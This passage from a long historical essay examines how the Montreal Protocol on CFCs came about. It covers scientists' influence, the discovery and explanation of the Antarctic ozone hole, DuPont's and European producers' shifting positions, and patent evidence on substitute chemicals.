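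At the next session, in Geneva at the end of April, Tolba declared that nobody could any longer oppose controls "on the ground of scientific dissent", according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). The modellers had been more cautious, warning that their models shared much of the same chemistry and could all be wrong in the same direction, and that nobody had properly validated any of them against the real atmosphere. The Würzburg meeting did establish that the American and European predictions had differed mainly because of the assumptions fed into the models. Japan, which had not been invited, complained and said its own expert would have to examine the results.

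### Three explanations of the experts' influence

Peter Haas, a political scientist, gives the experts the largest role. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, he argues that an epistemic community pushed CFC controls forward. He uses the term for a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and gain influence over governments. By his account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials took the evidence they gathered to governments and manufacturers, persuaded some decision-makers, and gained control of some decision-making channels. He thinks their most important success was changing the positions of the United States and DuPont, because this altered the situation facing every other government and firm.

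Haas drew on files from UNEP and the US State Department and on more than 35 interviews, which he conducted between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. The lists of participants confirm one of his points, that the network was small. Robert Watson of NASA, Donald Wuebbles, Dak Sze and Guy Brasseur all contributed to the 1985 assessment and then went to Würzburg. Some members also had a strong sense of who was outside the group. Speaking to Haas, one scientist at a non-governmental organisation called the opposing side "Martians".

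However, Haas held the interviews after the treaty had become a celebrated success, when people who had worked on it had good reason to remember their own part as decisive. The reasoning may also be circular. If members are defined partly by sharing the policy aim, finding them among the officials who supported controls doesn't show that membership changed those officials' minds.

Karen Litfin, another political scientist, doubted that agreement on the science led so directly to agreement on policy. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she emphasised the role of "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and choose which parts to stress. Her main examples were analysts at EPA, who drew attention to the total amount of chlorine building up in the stratosphere and looked many decades ahead. Both choices favoured strong controls. Stopping the rise in chlorine would require cuts of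 around 80%, whatever the ozone models predicted, whereas a modest ozone loss over 70 years could seem tolerable.

The Würzburg meeting provides some good evidence for Litfin's argument. EPA staff wrote the nine scenarios, including the assumption that developing countries already accounted for 24% of CFC-11 use. The scientists noted that people had questioned such shares, which had "a dominating influence" on the results. They asked for simpler scenarios alongside EPA's, including a pair that differed only in whether developing countries started with 25% or 10% of the total. When the extra runs arrived on 24 April, UNEP reported that future depletion depended strongly on that starting figure. Much of what looked like a scientific result therefore came from a judgement about markets made by officials at an agency that wanted controls.

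Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, put more weight on the assessments themselves. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argued that new research seldom moved governments by itself, but that an assessment could if it had enough authority to displace its rivals and answered a question negotiators faced. Earlier ozone assessments had mostly failed on these counts, and in his view the 1985 one succeeded. *The Stratosphere 1981* is a difficulty for this account, because it also had over 100 participants and several of the same sponsors but had no comparable effect. Parson's defenders can answer that UNEP and the European Commission had not sponsored it, and that no negotiation was then far enough along to use it.

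Knowing who changed position, and after what, would help in choosing between the three accounts. If Haas is right, the agencies and firms that included members of the network should have changed position first, and a report without such people to promote it should have had little effect. Litfin's account implies that positions could change when somebody presented old findings in a new way, and that governments could draw different conclusions from the same report. If Parson is right, even people outside the network should have stopped contesting the science once the joint assessment appeared, and rival national reports should no longer have featured in the debate.

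The record of the April session gives Parson some support. The European Community defended its position on the grounds of enforcement, markets and the number of countries likely to sign, and did not dispute the chemistry. But it also said that Lang's draft article had helped it reconsider its stance since February, which suggests that having a text to react to may have mattered as much as the models. Japan, meanwhile, was still citing scientific uncertainty.

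Britain is hard for Haas to explain. British scientists contributed to the 1985 assessment, and one was at Würzburg, yet their government remained among the most reluctant. Haas can reply that experts there had less access to decision-makers, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. Litfin can explain Britain more easily, since she would expect people in London and Washington to interpret the same findings differently. DuPont had close contact with the science through a modeller inside the assessment, but it also had to consider its competitors and its own research on substitutes. Interviews about persuasion can't separate those influences without evidence of how the company expected controls to affect its profits.

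## The Antarctic ozone hole and what it did to the negotiations

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference ended without controls on CFCs, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply. Their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), proposed that rising chlorine was the cause. Popular histories often treat the discovery as the start of serious action. For example, Burgess (2015) writes in *Benchmarks* that efforts to regulate CFC production "gained little traction" before it. The chief American negotiator remembered things differently, and it is hard to judge between the two accounts without knowing how much anyone understood about the hole before September 1987.

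### A thinning layer at Halley Bay

Staff at Halley Bay, at 76° south, had measured ozone since 1956 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which estimates the ozone overhead from the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. A typical ozone layer measures about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to 3 millimetres of pure ozone at ground-level pressure.

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and inherited a backlog of readings on paper. In *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, he describes preparing a display for an open day. People were worried that Concorde and spray cans were damaging the ozone layer, and he planned to reassure them by showing that ozone had not changed since the previous decade, but the figures did not match. As he worked through the backlog, he found that spring ozone had been declining since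 the late 1970s, and by 1984 the layer was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

Joseph Farman, who led the group, at first suspected a faulty instrument and ordered a new one, according to *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with two people who worked on the problem. The team published only after finding a smaller fall in ozone at a second station, at 65° south.

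Winds in the lower stratosphere did not seem to have changed, so Farman and colleagues looked for a chemical cause. They suggested that the extreme cold, which lasts from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox, made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the chlorine, but they thought it worked mainly by upsetting the balance between two nitrogen gases, and their explanation left out the ice clouds that later proved essential.

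They also criticised the forecasts then in use, which came largely from one-dimensional models of the air at 30° north. These models predicted little change for at least another decade, and readers often applied the results to the whole world. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that chemists had expected CFC damage to appear first at about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose, and to reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade. The Antarctic loss was concentrated at 15 to 20 kilometres and was at least thirty times as fast. The discovery was therefore evidence against the models as well as against CFCs, and a cautious reader could doubt that CFCs had caused a loss that the CFC theory had not predicted.

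Some scientists doubted the measurements too. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at NOAA, remembers colleagues at meetings saying that the British group must be wrong. Farman recalled hearing very little reaction until the US embassy rang to say that Robert Watson of NASA was bringing over satellite maps.

### The readings NASA did not throw away

A story about the hole's discovery that has reached textbooks is mostly wrong. It holds that NASA's satellites recorded the hole first but nobody noticed, because programmers had set the computers to reject such low values as errors. Benedick repeated it to the Senate in 2005, and Burgess gives a version in which NASA discarded the readings as instrument error.

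NASA's software calculated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units. The software was unreliable far outside that range, so it flagged any total below 180 units but kept the data. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not reach the October 1983 readings until mid-1984, when the number of flags jumped.

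Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data, say that the team noticed within hours. The satellite was well past its one-year design life, so they first suspected a fault and then looked for ground measurements to compare. The only current Antarctic figures in the international archive came from the South Pole station, which reported a normal 300 units. Halley Bay did not send its data to the archive. The South Pole figures later turned out to be wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984 the station sent new measurements directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary that December for a conference in Prague the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

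Richard McPeters had given much the same account in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990), a statistician's attempt to trace the story. McPeters blamed a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data at the time and gave a mistaken answer on the television programme *NOVA*.

Bhartia and McPeters had a reputation to defend, but published sources support their main points. The conference summary appeared in print in 1985, and the South Pole group published its retraction in 1986. Farman was more critical, recalling that something like 70% of one October's data carried flags and that nobody was looking at them. The summary shows that somebody had looked by December 1984, but not how promptly.

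In October 1983 Shanklin also wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report values of around 200 units at Halley Bay and ask whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops measured ozone with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there passed the question to the satellite team in Maryland, which had not yet processed the data anyway. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, meanwhile reported low readings from 1982 at another Antarctic station, but he presented them at a conference and few people noticed. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who reviewed the episode on the blog RealClimate, concluded that the delay came mainly from poor communication between research groups. He also thought that if Farman had not published, someone else would have soon enough, with a similar effect on the treaty talks.

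### How the hole became a public issue

The NASA team showed the first map of the hole in Prague in August 1985. It confirmed the British result and showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent, which no single station could have shown. Later that month Sherwood Rowland attended a meeting in Salzburg where the images attracted a lot of attention. As in 1974, he took the finding to the public himself. He borrowed one of the images and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November, six months after the British paper. Rowland is usually credited with the phrase "ozone hole", though Farman thought it came from questions at a press briefing.

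The phrase "ozone hole" exaggerated the loss, since plenty of ozone remained, but readers could understand it immediately. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who compared public understanding of ozone and climate change in a 2000 article, thought this explained much of the difference. Most people have little time for science they do not need, so a finding spreads only if it feels urgent, is of some use in daily life or conversation, and connects with something they already know. The hole met all of these conditions. Viewers of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* already knew the idea of a shield that stops deadly rays, so they could easily see why a hole in it was dangerous. The hole also gave people a reason to stay out of the sun. The greenhouse effect takes several minutes to explain, and popular films had nothing similar to compare it to.

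In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), Solomon says she thinks societies deal well with environmental problems that are personal, perceptible and practical. Ozone loss was personal because it threatened people with skin cancer, perceptible because anyone could understand the satellite images, and practical because people could switch from spray deodorants to roll-ons and sticks with almost no inconvenience.

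These conditions fit the ozone story as a whole better than they fit 1985. Americans had given up CFC sprays ten years earlier, without any picture of a hole. By the time the picture existed, shoppers could do little about most of the remaining American uses. The hole was also over a continent with almost no inhabitants. Scientists still had no clear evidence of thinning over populated areas, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease, as Benedick points out. The public was connecting an image from Antarctica with a cancer warning that came from models of the rest of the world. The connection was reasonable, but scientists had not yet established it.

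Ungar and Solomon also started from cases in which the public did respond, so their conditions may fit those cases without predicting when the public will respond to others. The conditions are more useful for explaining why the hole got attention than for showing what governments did about it.

### Competing explanations

Scientists proposed several theories of the hole within about a year. In *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, Hartmann, Watson and colleagues sort them into three groups and compare each with measurements from 1986 and 1987.

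Some meteorologists blamed a change in air movements. Air over Antarctica in spring normally sinks, bringing ozone down from above. If it had begun to rise instead, it would have brought up air with little ozone from below, thinning the layer without destroying any ozone. Farman thought his group had already ruled this out, because its records showed no shift in winds or temperatures during the years when ozone fell. He complained that people kept telling him air movements explained all of the loss.

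Others thought the sun was causing the hole. When the sun is active, nitrogen oxides form at very high altitudes. If these drifted down into the polar stratosphere, they could destroy ozone, and the hole would come and go with the solar cycle of about 11 years. Shanklin thought the Halley Bay record had ruled this out from the start, since it covered more than one cycle. The satellite record was too short to rule it out.

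The third theory was chlorine, but it needed new chemistry. Solomon, who was 29 when the British paper appeared, tried to reproduce the hole in a computer model in several ways, including with nitrogen from the aurora and with changes in air movement. None of them worked. She then remembered the reaction that laboratory chemists had dismissed because it happened only on the walls of their glass tubes, between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in these two gases, which do not attack ozone. Polar explorers had been describing clouds in the stratosphere for a century or more, and Solomon realised that cloud particles would offer the same kind of surface as the glass:

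HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The chlorine molecule (Cl2) escapes into the air, where spring sunlight splits it into two atoms that attack ozone. The nitric acid (HNO3) stays in the ice. Nitrogen dioxide normally ends the damage by combining with chlorine monoxide to form chlorine nitrate again. The chlorine therefore stays active for longer if the nitrogen is frozen into cloud particles, especially if the larger particles fall out of the stratosphere. When Solomon added the reaction to her model, about 30% of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared. She published the idea in 1986 with Rowland, Rolando Garcia and Donald Wuebbles. They had the wrong reaction for the last step of the cycle, and other chemists corrected it the following year.

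Scientists could test the theories because each predicted a different mix of gases inside the hole. If the sun was responsible, nitrogen oxides should be unusually abundant. If ice clouds were responsible, nitrogen oxides and hydrogen chloride should both be scarce and reactive chlorine abundant. If a change in air movements was responsible, there was no particular reason to expect reactive chlorine.

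In August 1986 Solomon and other scientists flew to McMurdo, the main American base in Antarctica. Her group used rooftop mirrors to direct moonlight into an instrument that identified gases by the colours they absorbed. They found about a hundred times more chlorine dioxide, a by-product of reactive chlorine, than normal. A second group detected high levels of chlorine monoxide with microwave equipment. Solomon says she took care not to spread the news before other scientists had reviewed it, and the results came out in journals during 1987.

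Watson organised a larger expedition for the southern spring of 1987. A DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane flew from Chile into the hole. The spy plane's instruments measured 0.5 to 4 parts per billion of reactive nitrogen and the compounds that store it inside the chemically disturbed region, compared with 8 to 12 outside. The solar theory required more inside than outside. Instruments on the DC-8 measured hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride, two acids that form when CFCs break down. There is normally about four times as much hydrogen chloride as hydrogen fluoride, but inside the hole there was less hydrogen chloride. Air movement should have affected both gases in much the same way, whereas cloud reactions would use up the hydrogen chloride but not the hydrogen fluoride.

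Scientists still had to explain why ozone had remained steady for decades as chlorine rose, then dropped so quickly. Hartmann and colleagues describe a possible explanation published in 1988. In the full sequence of reactions, each molecule of hydrogen chloride uses up two molecules of nitrogen dioxide. If there is less than half as much hydrogen chloride as nitrogen oxides, the hydrogen chloride runs out first and the remaining nitrogen oxides return the chlorine to an inactive form. Above that ratio, the nitrogen oxides run out first and chlorine can go on destroying ozone. A small rise in chlorine past this threshold could therefore cause a sudden loss of ozone, which forecasts of gradual thinning had not included.

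The aircraft were still flying when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. According to Benedick, the scientists announced their first results about two weeks later. They reported high levels of chlorine and the largest seasonal ozone loss so far.

### What was known when each side moved

The table compares the main steps toward the treaty with the state of knowledge about the hole.

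| Date | Step toward a treaty | Knowledge of the hole |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention and aim for a CFC protocol in 1987 | A few low readings, known to small groups of scientists |
| September 1986 | An alliance of American CFC makers and users accepts international controls | Satellites have confirmed the hole; the McMurdo team is still taking measurements |
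| December 1986 | Formal talks on a protocol open | Unpublished measurements point to chlorine |
| April 1987 | UNEP's head declares that science is no longer a reason to oppose controls | Chlorine is gaining support, but the other theories survive |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the protocol | Aircraft are collecting the decisive data |

Governments set the 1987 target before they knew about the hole. Every later step came after the discovery, but also after other developments. The large joint assessment of the atmosphere appeared in 1986, and American officials were also under legal pressure. In *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, Morris (2021) argues that a petition compelled EPA to produce its plan for the ozone layer long before the science was certain.

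The hole was less severe in October 1986, the last time it formed before formal talks opened, than it had been a year earlier. Satellites recorded an October average near 80° south of 319 units in 1979, 192 in 1985 and 212 in 1986. *Recent measurements of Antarctic ozone depletion* (1986), a report on the latest readings from Halley Bay, said that nobody could yet tell whether the loss had reached its limit. The average fell to 157, about half the 1979 level, in October 1987, after the treaty was complete.

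### Whether the hole moved the delegates

Benedick told the Senate that most scientists during the negotiations considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The case for controls therefore rested on theory, and he regarded the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to visible harm. Stephen Andersen, who worked with industry on replacing CFCs and later helped lead one of the treaty's expert panels, partly confirms this in the interview with the Future of Life Institute. He recalls scientists warning the negotiators that the hole might have another explanation and that they should hold off.

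The terms of the treaty also support Benedick, because they suggest that negotiators were not trying to close the hole. Anyone who accepted Farman's explanation could see that chlorine had already passed the level at which the hole opened, and would have to fall for the hole to close. Benedick later put the necessary level at about two parts per billion, when the air contained three and the amount was rising. The treaty's cuts were too small to bring chlorine down to that level. The Würzburg forecasts also looked nothing like what was already happening over Antarctica.

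Britain also doesn't fit the popular account. Its scientists had found the hole, yet its government remained one of the main opponents of strict controls. Benedick alleges that in 1985 Britain, for political reasons, stopped funding the Antarctic research that had led to the discovery, and that the American chemical manufacturers' association made up the money because it wanted the question settled.

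Others who know the history well think the hole mattered a great deal. Litfin thinks it changed the mood of the talks even though negotiators left it out of the formal case. Solomon told Drollette that it played a large role in bringing countries on board, because people saw Antarctica as an early warning. Andersen remembers it as a great reinforcement for officials who had been expecting such evidence. By September 1987, he says, a lot of uncertainty remained, but policymakers had talked to their own scientists and felt confident enough to go ahead. The historians Sebastian Grevsmühl and Régis Briday, who have studied NASA's images as tools of diplomacy, have also examined the negotiators' claim that they deliberately ignored the hole.

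The hole could well have influenced delegates even if they kept it out of the formal argument. Suppose a delegate thought there was only a one in three chance that CFCs had caused it. That would be too uncertain to put in a treaty text or use against a sceptical government. But it would also mean a one in three chance that CFCs had already destroyed a large share of the ozone over a continent, decades before anyone expected serious damage. A sensible delegate would then worry more about delay and trust the reassuring forecasts less. So Benedick can be right about what the delegates argued, and Litfin about why some of them were in more of a hurry.

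Neither side's witnesses are neutral. Benedick was speaking in 2005 to senators who were also interested in climate change, and a treaty based on theory alone was a better precedent for acting early. Solomon and Shanklin built their reputations on their work on the hole. Bhartia and McPeters also had reason to play up its importance, but they are more careful. They write that the discovery "arguably" did not directly influence the signing in 1987, and they see a much clearer effect on how the public and policymakers accepted the phase-out of CFCs.

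There is only a little evidence about who changed position because of the hole, though it would be more helpful than general recollections. The Toronto Group, which had pushed for controls since before 1985, consisted entirely of northern countries. Benedick's list of governments willing to act despite the uncertainty also includes Australia and New Zealand, which are much closer to the hole. We would expect this if the discovery had brought in new supporters, but Benedick does not say when or why the two governments decided.

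Late in the talks, some officials in Washington tried to weaken the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick says that Congress, scientists, the press and the public responded with ridicule, and that President Reagan then personally confirmed support for strong controls. Politicians could clearly now get into trouble over ozone, which had not been true in the early 1980s. Pictures of the hole probably contributed to this change, but the obvious reason for the ridicule was skin cancer, which Americans had been hearing about since 1974.

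UKRI makes a much stronger claim, citing an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that without the British team's discovery the protocol would have come five to ten years later. This is hard to believe, because NASA had already submitted its own findings for the Prague conference, so without Farman's paper the world would have learned of the hole about three months later. The estimate is more plausible if it assumes that nobody found the hole at all, but governments would still have had a target date, an international assessment and a draft to negotiate over. They might well have agreed on something weaker in 1987, or missed the date by a year or two.

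Andersen thinks the hole had its quickest effect on companies that used CFCs, such as electronics firms. DuPont and other producers had assured these companies that the chemicals were safe. When the hole appeared, he says, the companies panicked and rushed to find alternatives, and some understood the science faster than the policymakers did. They had no particular attachment to CFCs, and the risk of losing a key supply was reason enough to look for a replacement before chemists agreed on the cause. The producers had a more complicated decision because they had factories to protect and possible substitutes to sell.

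## DuPont, its rivals and the search for CFC substitutes

By the mid-1980s CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont. American producers had excess capacity after spray-can makers stopped buying, and Maxwell and Briscoe show that inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for over a decade. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The company could have managed without them, but it had little reason to give them up while it had no replacement and its competitors kept selling them.

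### From abandoned research to the 1988 promise

DuPont started looking for CFC alternatives in the mid-1970s. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) puts its spending in the second half of that decade at some $70 million. A company spokeswoman gave a much lower total, $15 million, in a September 1987 Los Angeles Times report, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Neither source breaks its figure down, so the two figures may cover different things.

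In 1980 DuPont reported that it had identified several compounds that were safe for the ozone layer and could replace CFCs in some uses. It then stopped funding the research because the pressure to regulate was fading and customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Also in 1980, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and users, to fight the EPA's proposed freeze on production.

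DuPont reconsidered in June 1986. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of its CFC division, and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, reviewed the evidence using new sales figures. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost spray-can sales, and the company expected growth of several per cent a year to continue. Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those of the 1985 international assessment, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

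DuPont waited for the Alliance to accept international controls in September 1986, then released its own statement with a covering letter dated 26 September. DuPont still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but it admitted that nobody could name a safe rate of growth, and it backed a protocol to limit emissions worldwide.

DuPont's statements about substitutes probably mattered more. The company explained that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise them. It thought that, with the right incentives, companies could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, which would allow time for toxicity tests, new factories and redesigned equipment. Opponents of controls had long argued that regulation must wait for substitutes, but the largest producer was now telling governments that companies would not commercialise substitutes until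 regulation, or something else, made customers pay more.

DuPont was not yet offering to stop making CFCs. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA was pressing for ten. When governments adopted the treaty in September 1987, DuPont's spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to US senators, assuring them that the company stood by its 1975 pledge to stop production if the evidence required it. Greenpeace cites the letter as part of DuPont's continuing campaign against effective controls.

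Twenty days later, just after the Ozone Trends Panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case from INSEAD, describes the decision as the end of "nearly two decades of tergiversation", but the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was then less than 14 years old.

### The European producers

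Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst did not want to follow DuPont in 1986. Benedick told the Senate that the European Community based its position largely on data and arguments from a few companies, including these three. He thought the companies mainly wanted to protect their market share and delay the cost of switching for as long as possible. Their executives sat on official delegations, which helped them pursue these aims.

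European firms suspected DuPont of having made a secret breakthrough and of wanting a treaty that would force everyone to buy its new products. In January 1987 their trade committee accepted a limit on world CFC production, but only one high enough to let output keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

European and American producers also had different customers. European producers still sold large amounts of CFCs for spray cans, and spray makers could switch to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's proposed replacements. A producer that lost this business would have nothing to sell in its place. DuPont had already lost most of its spray-can sales, and many of its remaining customers made refrigerators and air conditioners, which would probably need another fluorine-based chemical. Under tight controls, DuPont therefore had a better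 chance than ICI or Atochem of replacing lost CFC sales with sales of substitutes. Falkner's account of events after 1987 supports this. European producers promoted HCFC-22 for sprays, but the spray industry switched to hydrocarbons within about two years.

The Europeans did not stay united. ICI moved quickly into HFCs and tried to persuade the British government that an early switch to them was possible, while Atochem, like DuPont, invested in both HCFCs and HFCs. Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and in April 1989 it set itself a deadline of 1995. Greenpeace had been campaigning against Hoechst since late 1987, but activists did not climb the cranes at its Frankfurt plant until the summer of 1989, after the company had made its decision. CFCs were about 0.5% of Hoechst's sales, and its managers did not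 think them worth more bad publicity. Public pressure seems to have mattered at Hoechst mainly because CFCs were worth so little to the company.

### Why DuPont changed its position

The best-documented motive is fear that the United States would act alone again. American producers had already lost part of the world market because of the 1978 spray-can ban. In 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry moved first. In its statement that September, DuPont stressed trade and argued that only international cooperation would work. In 1987 testimony quoted by Greenpeace, the company told Congress that no crisis "demands unilateral regulation". That December EPA proposed domestic rules to carry out the treaty's 50%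 cut, instead of the 95% its administrator had once wanted, and the Alliance praised them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

Much of this evidence dates from the time, and all of it is consistent. It explains why DuPont wanted a treaty instead of American rules, but it does less to explain the company's promise of March 1988, which went further than any government then required.

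Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were bulk chemicals that many companies could make. The substitutes needed difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large firms could compete. The substitutes' projected price was five to ten times that of CFCs, and customers would pay it only if regulation made CFCs scarce. Even a freeze would help, because refrigerator makers would not design new models around a chemical that might run short.

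However, DuPont asked for a freeze and a long transition, while a company hoping for quick profits from substitutes should have wanted deep cuts. A freeze might also have been profitable, since it would raise the price of the CFCs DuPont was still selling. Profit seems to better explain why DuPont could accept controls than why it began to support them in 1986. Some observers have also suggested that expiring patents mattered. DuPont officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe, whose account of the company's motives relied partly on its help.

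DuPont always said that it had followed the science. In December 1986 the newsletter writer Peter Montague reported that a spokesman had attributed the new policy to recent findings about CFCs and to the 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole. The September statement, however, doesn't mention Antarctica. Forecasts alone also seem an unlikely explanation, since the 1979 estimates had been much worse and had not moved the company. The CFC market, however, had changed by 1986. The models had always predicted serious ozone losses if emissions grew quickly, and DuPont's sales data now suggested that they would. Peter Haas credits a network of like-minded experts with winning DuPont over. His account fits the fact that McFarland, a scientist at the company, worked with the same models as the government's researchers.

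The case that science drove DuPont's decision is stronger for 1988. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and he and Steed recommended ending CFC production as soon as the panel's report came out. A DuPont official later testified that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because the company had decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes. Falkner adds that most CFC users read the same report and went on defending the treaty as it stood. An ICI executive was also unimpressed at the time, remarking that everyone already knew CFCs would eventually disappear.

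Concern for its reputation probably affected DuPont's timing. Its vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that another producer would announce first and take the credit. The company had also learned to get ahead of regulation. Irving Shapiro, the lawyer who ran it from 1974, had broken with the industry's habit of fighting every environmental bill, and in 1980 DuPont supported a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. There is much less evidence that it feared being sued over CFCs, and Maxwell and Briscoe do not mention lawsuits among its reasons.

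### Whether the substitutes already existed

Many writers explain the treaty by saying that replacements for CFCs were ready before governments negotiated it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. If so, the treaty mostly formalized a change that was happening anyway, and it gives us little reason for hope about problems without a ready solution.

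In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2021) tested this by measuring how research on substitutes changed after the treaty. A revised version appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* (Dugoua, 2025). The study covers 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates, all of them HCFCs or HFCs. Dugoua searched for their names in American patents from 1976 onwards and scientific articles from 1970 onwards, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The numbers of both were low and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply.

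Research on chemicals in general might also have been growing, so Dugoua needed a comparison group. It came from the list of hazardous air pollutants, chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law regulates for reasons unrelated to ozone. Industry uses many of them in ways similar to the substitutes. Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before 1987, then subtracted the change in the average comparison chemical after 1987 from the change in the average substitute. This method is known as difference-in-differences. The calculation also adjusted for the subjects of the patents and articles, which software inferred from their wording.

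By this measure, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Articles rose by over 500%. The increase became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, about as soon as one would expect new research to appear.

The headline figures may be too high, because over a third of the patents name more than one substitute and the method counts these more than once. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) also reports a second test, which treats all 14 molecules as one and compares them with a weighted blend of other chemicals. The increases in this test are still large, at about 135% for patents and 177% for articles.

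Dugoua argues that if firms had already invented the substitutes and kept them secret, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable, before competitors could. Monthly patent figures instead rose gradually. In the weeks after the treaty, however, DuPont and its American rival Allied applied for several patents that other inventors later cited heavily. The Europeans therefore had some grounds for suspicion, since these two companies probably had a head start, but most of DuPont's and Allied's patents also came after 1989.

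To check whether consumers could have caused the increase, Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes used in industrial products few consumers would notice. Patents on almost all of these also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation but doesn't isolate the treaty's effect. The Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's promise both came in early 1988, and they would have encouraged research on CFC substitutes without affecting research on benzene. DuPont had also revived its own programme in 1986, when a treaty was only a prospect. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the treaty, its later revisions, the domestic laws that followed and any other ozone news of those years. The 2021 version concluded that this whole period of regulation had triggered "almost all" of the research on substitutes, but the 2023 conclusion omits that phrase.

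### A molecule and a product

Most of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "substitute". If the word means a suitable molecule, the substitutes were known in 1987. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, and some of the patents date from the 1930s. A good replacement had to resemble a CFC closely enough to work in similar equipment but contain less chlorine or none, which left a fairly short list. HCFC-22 was already on sale in large quantities.

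Refrigerator makers could not buy most of the possible substitutes, though. Someone first had to learn whether years of exposure would harm factory workers, find a cheap way to make thousands of tonnes, and develop lubricants and seals that the new gas would not ruin. American patents mentioning HFC-134a, for example, which eventually replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, rose from an average of about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. The producers considered toxicity testing so burdensome that in late 1987 and early 1988 they pooled it in joint programmes, which began with 13 companies. At the same time, they were racing one another to build the factories. DuPont alone spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

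So both accounts can be largely right. Companies could make some early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, reducing leaks and using HCFC-22 or hydrocarbons where these worked. The later cuts needed products that did not yet exist. In 1987 firms had good reason to expect that they could develop these products, but they could have been wrong.

The distinction also matters for economic theory. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that countries join environmental treaties in large numbers only when the cuts are so cheap that they would have made most of them anyway. Dugoua's answer is that a modest treaty can change the costs. In the 2021 version, if c is the cost of cutting one more unit, q is the amount cut and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

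c(this period) = c(last period) × (1 − r)^q(last period)

If r is 0.02 and countries cut 10 units in the first period, the next cut costs about 18% less (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). A target that was too expensive in one round of negotiations can then be affordable in the next. The equation assumes that cutting emissions lowers costs, so it can't prove that this happened, but the patent record is at least consistent with it.

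### The solvent that nobody expected to replace

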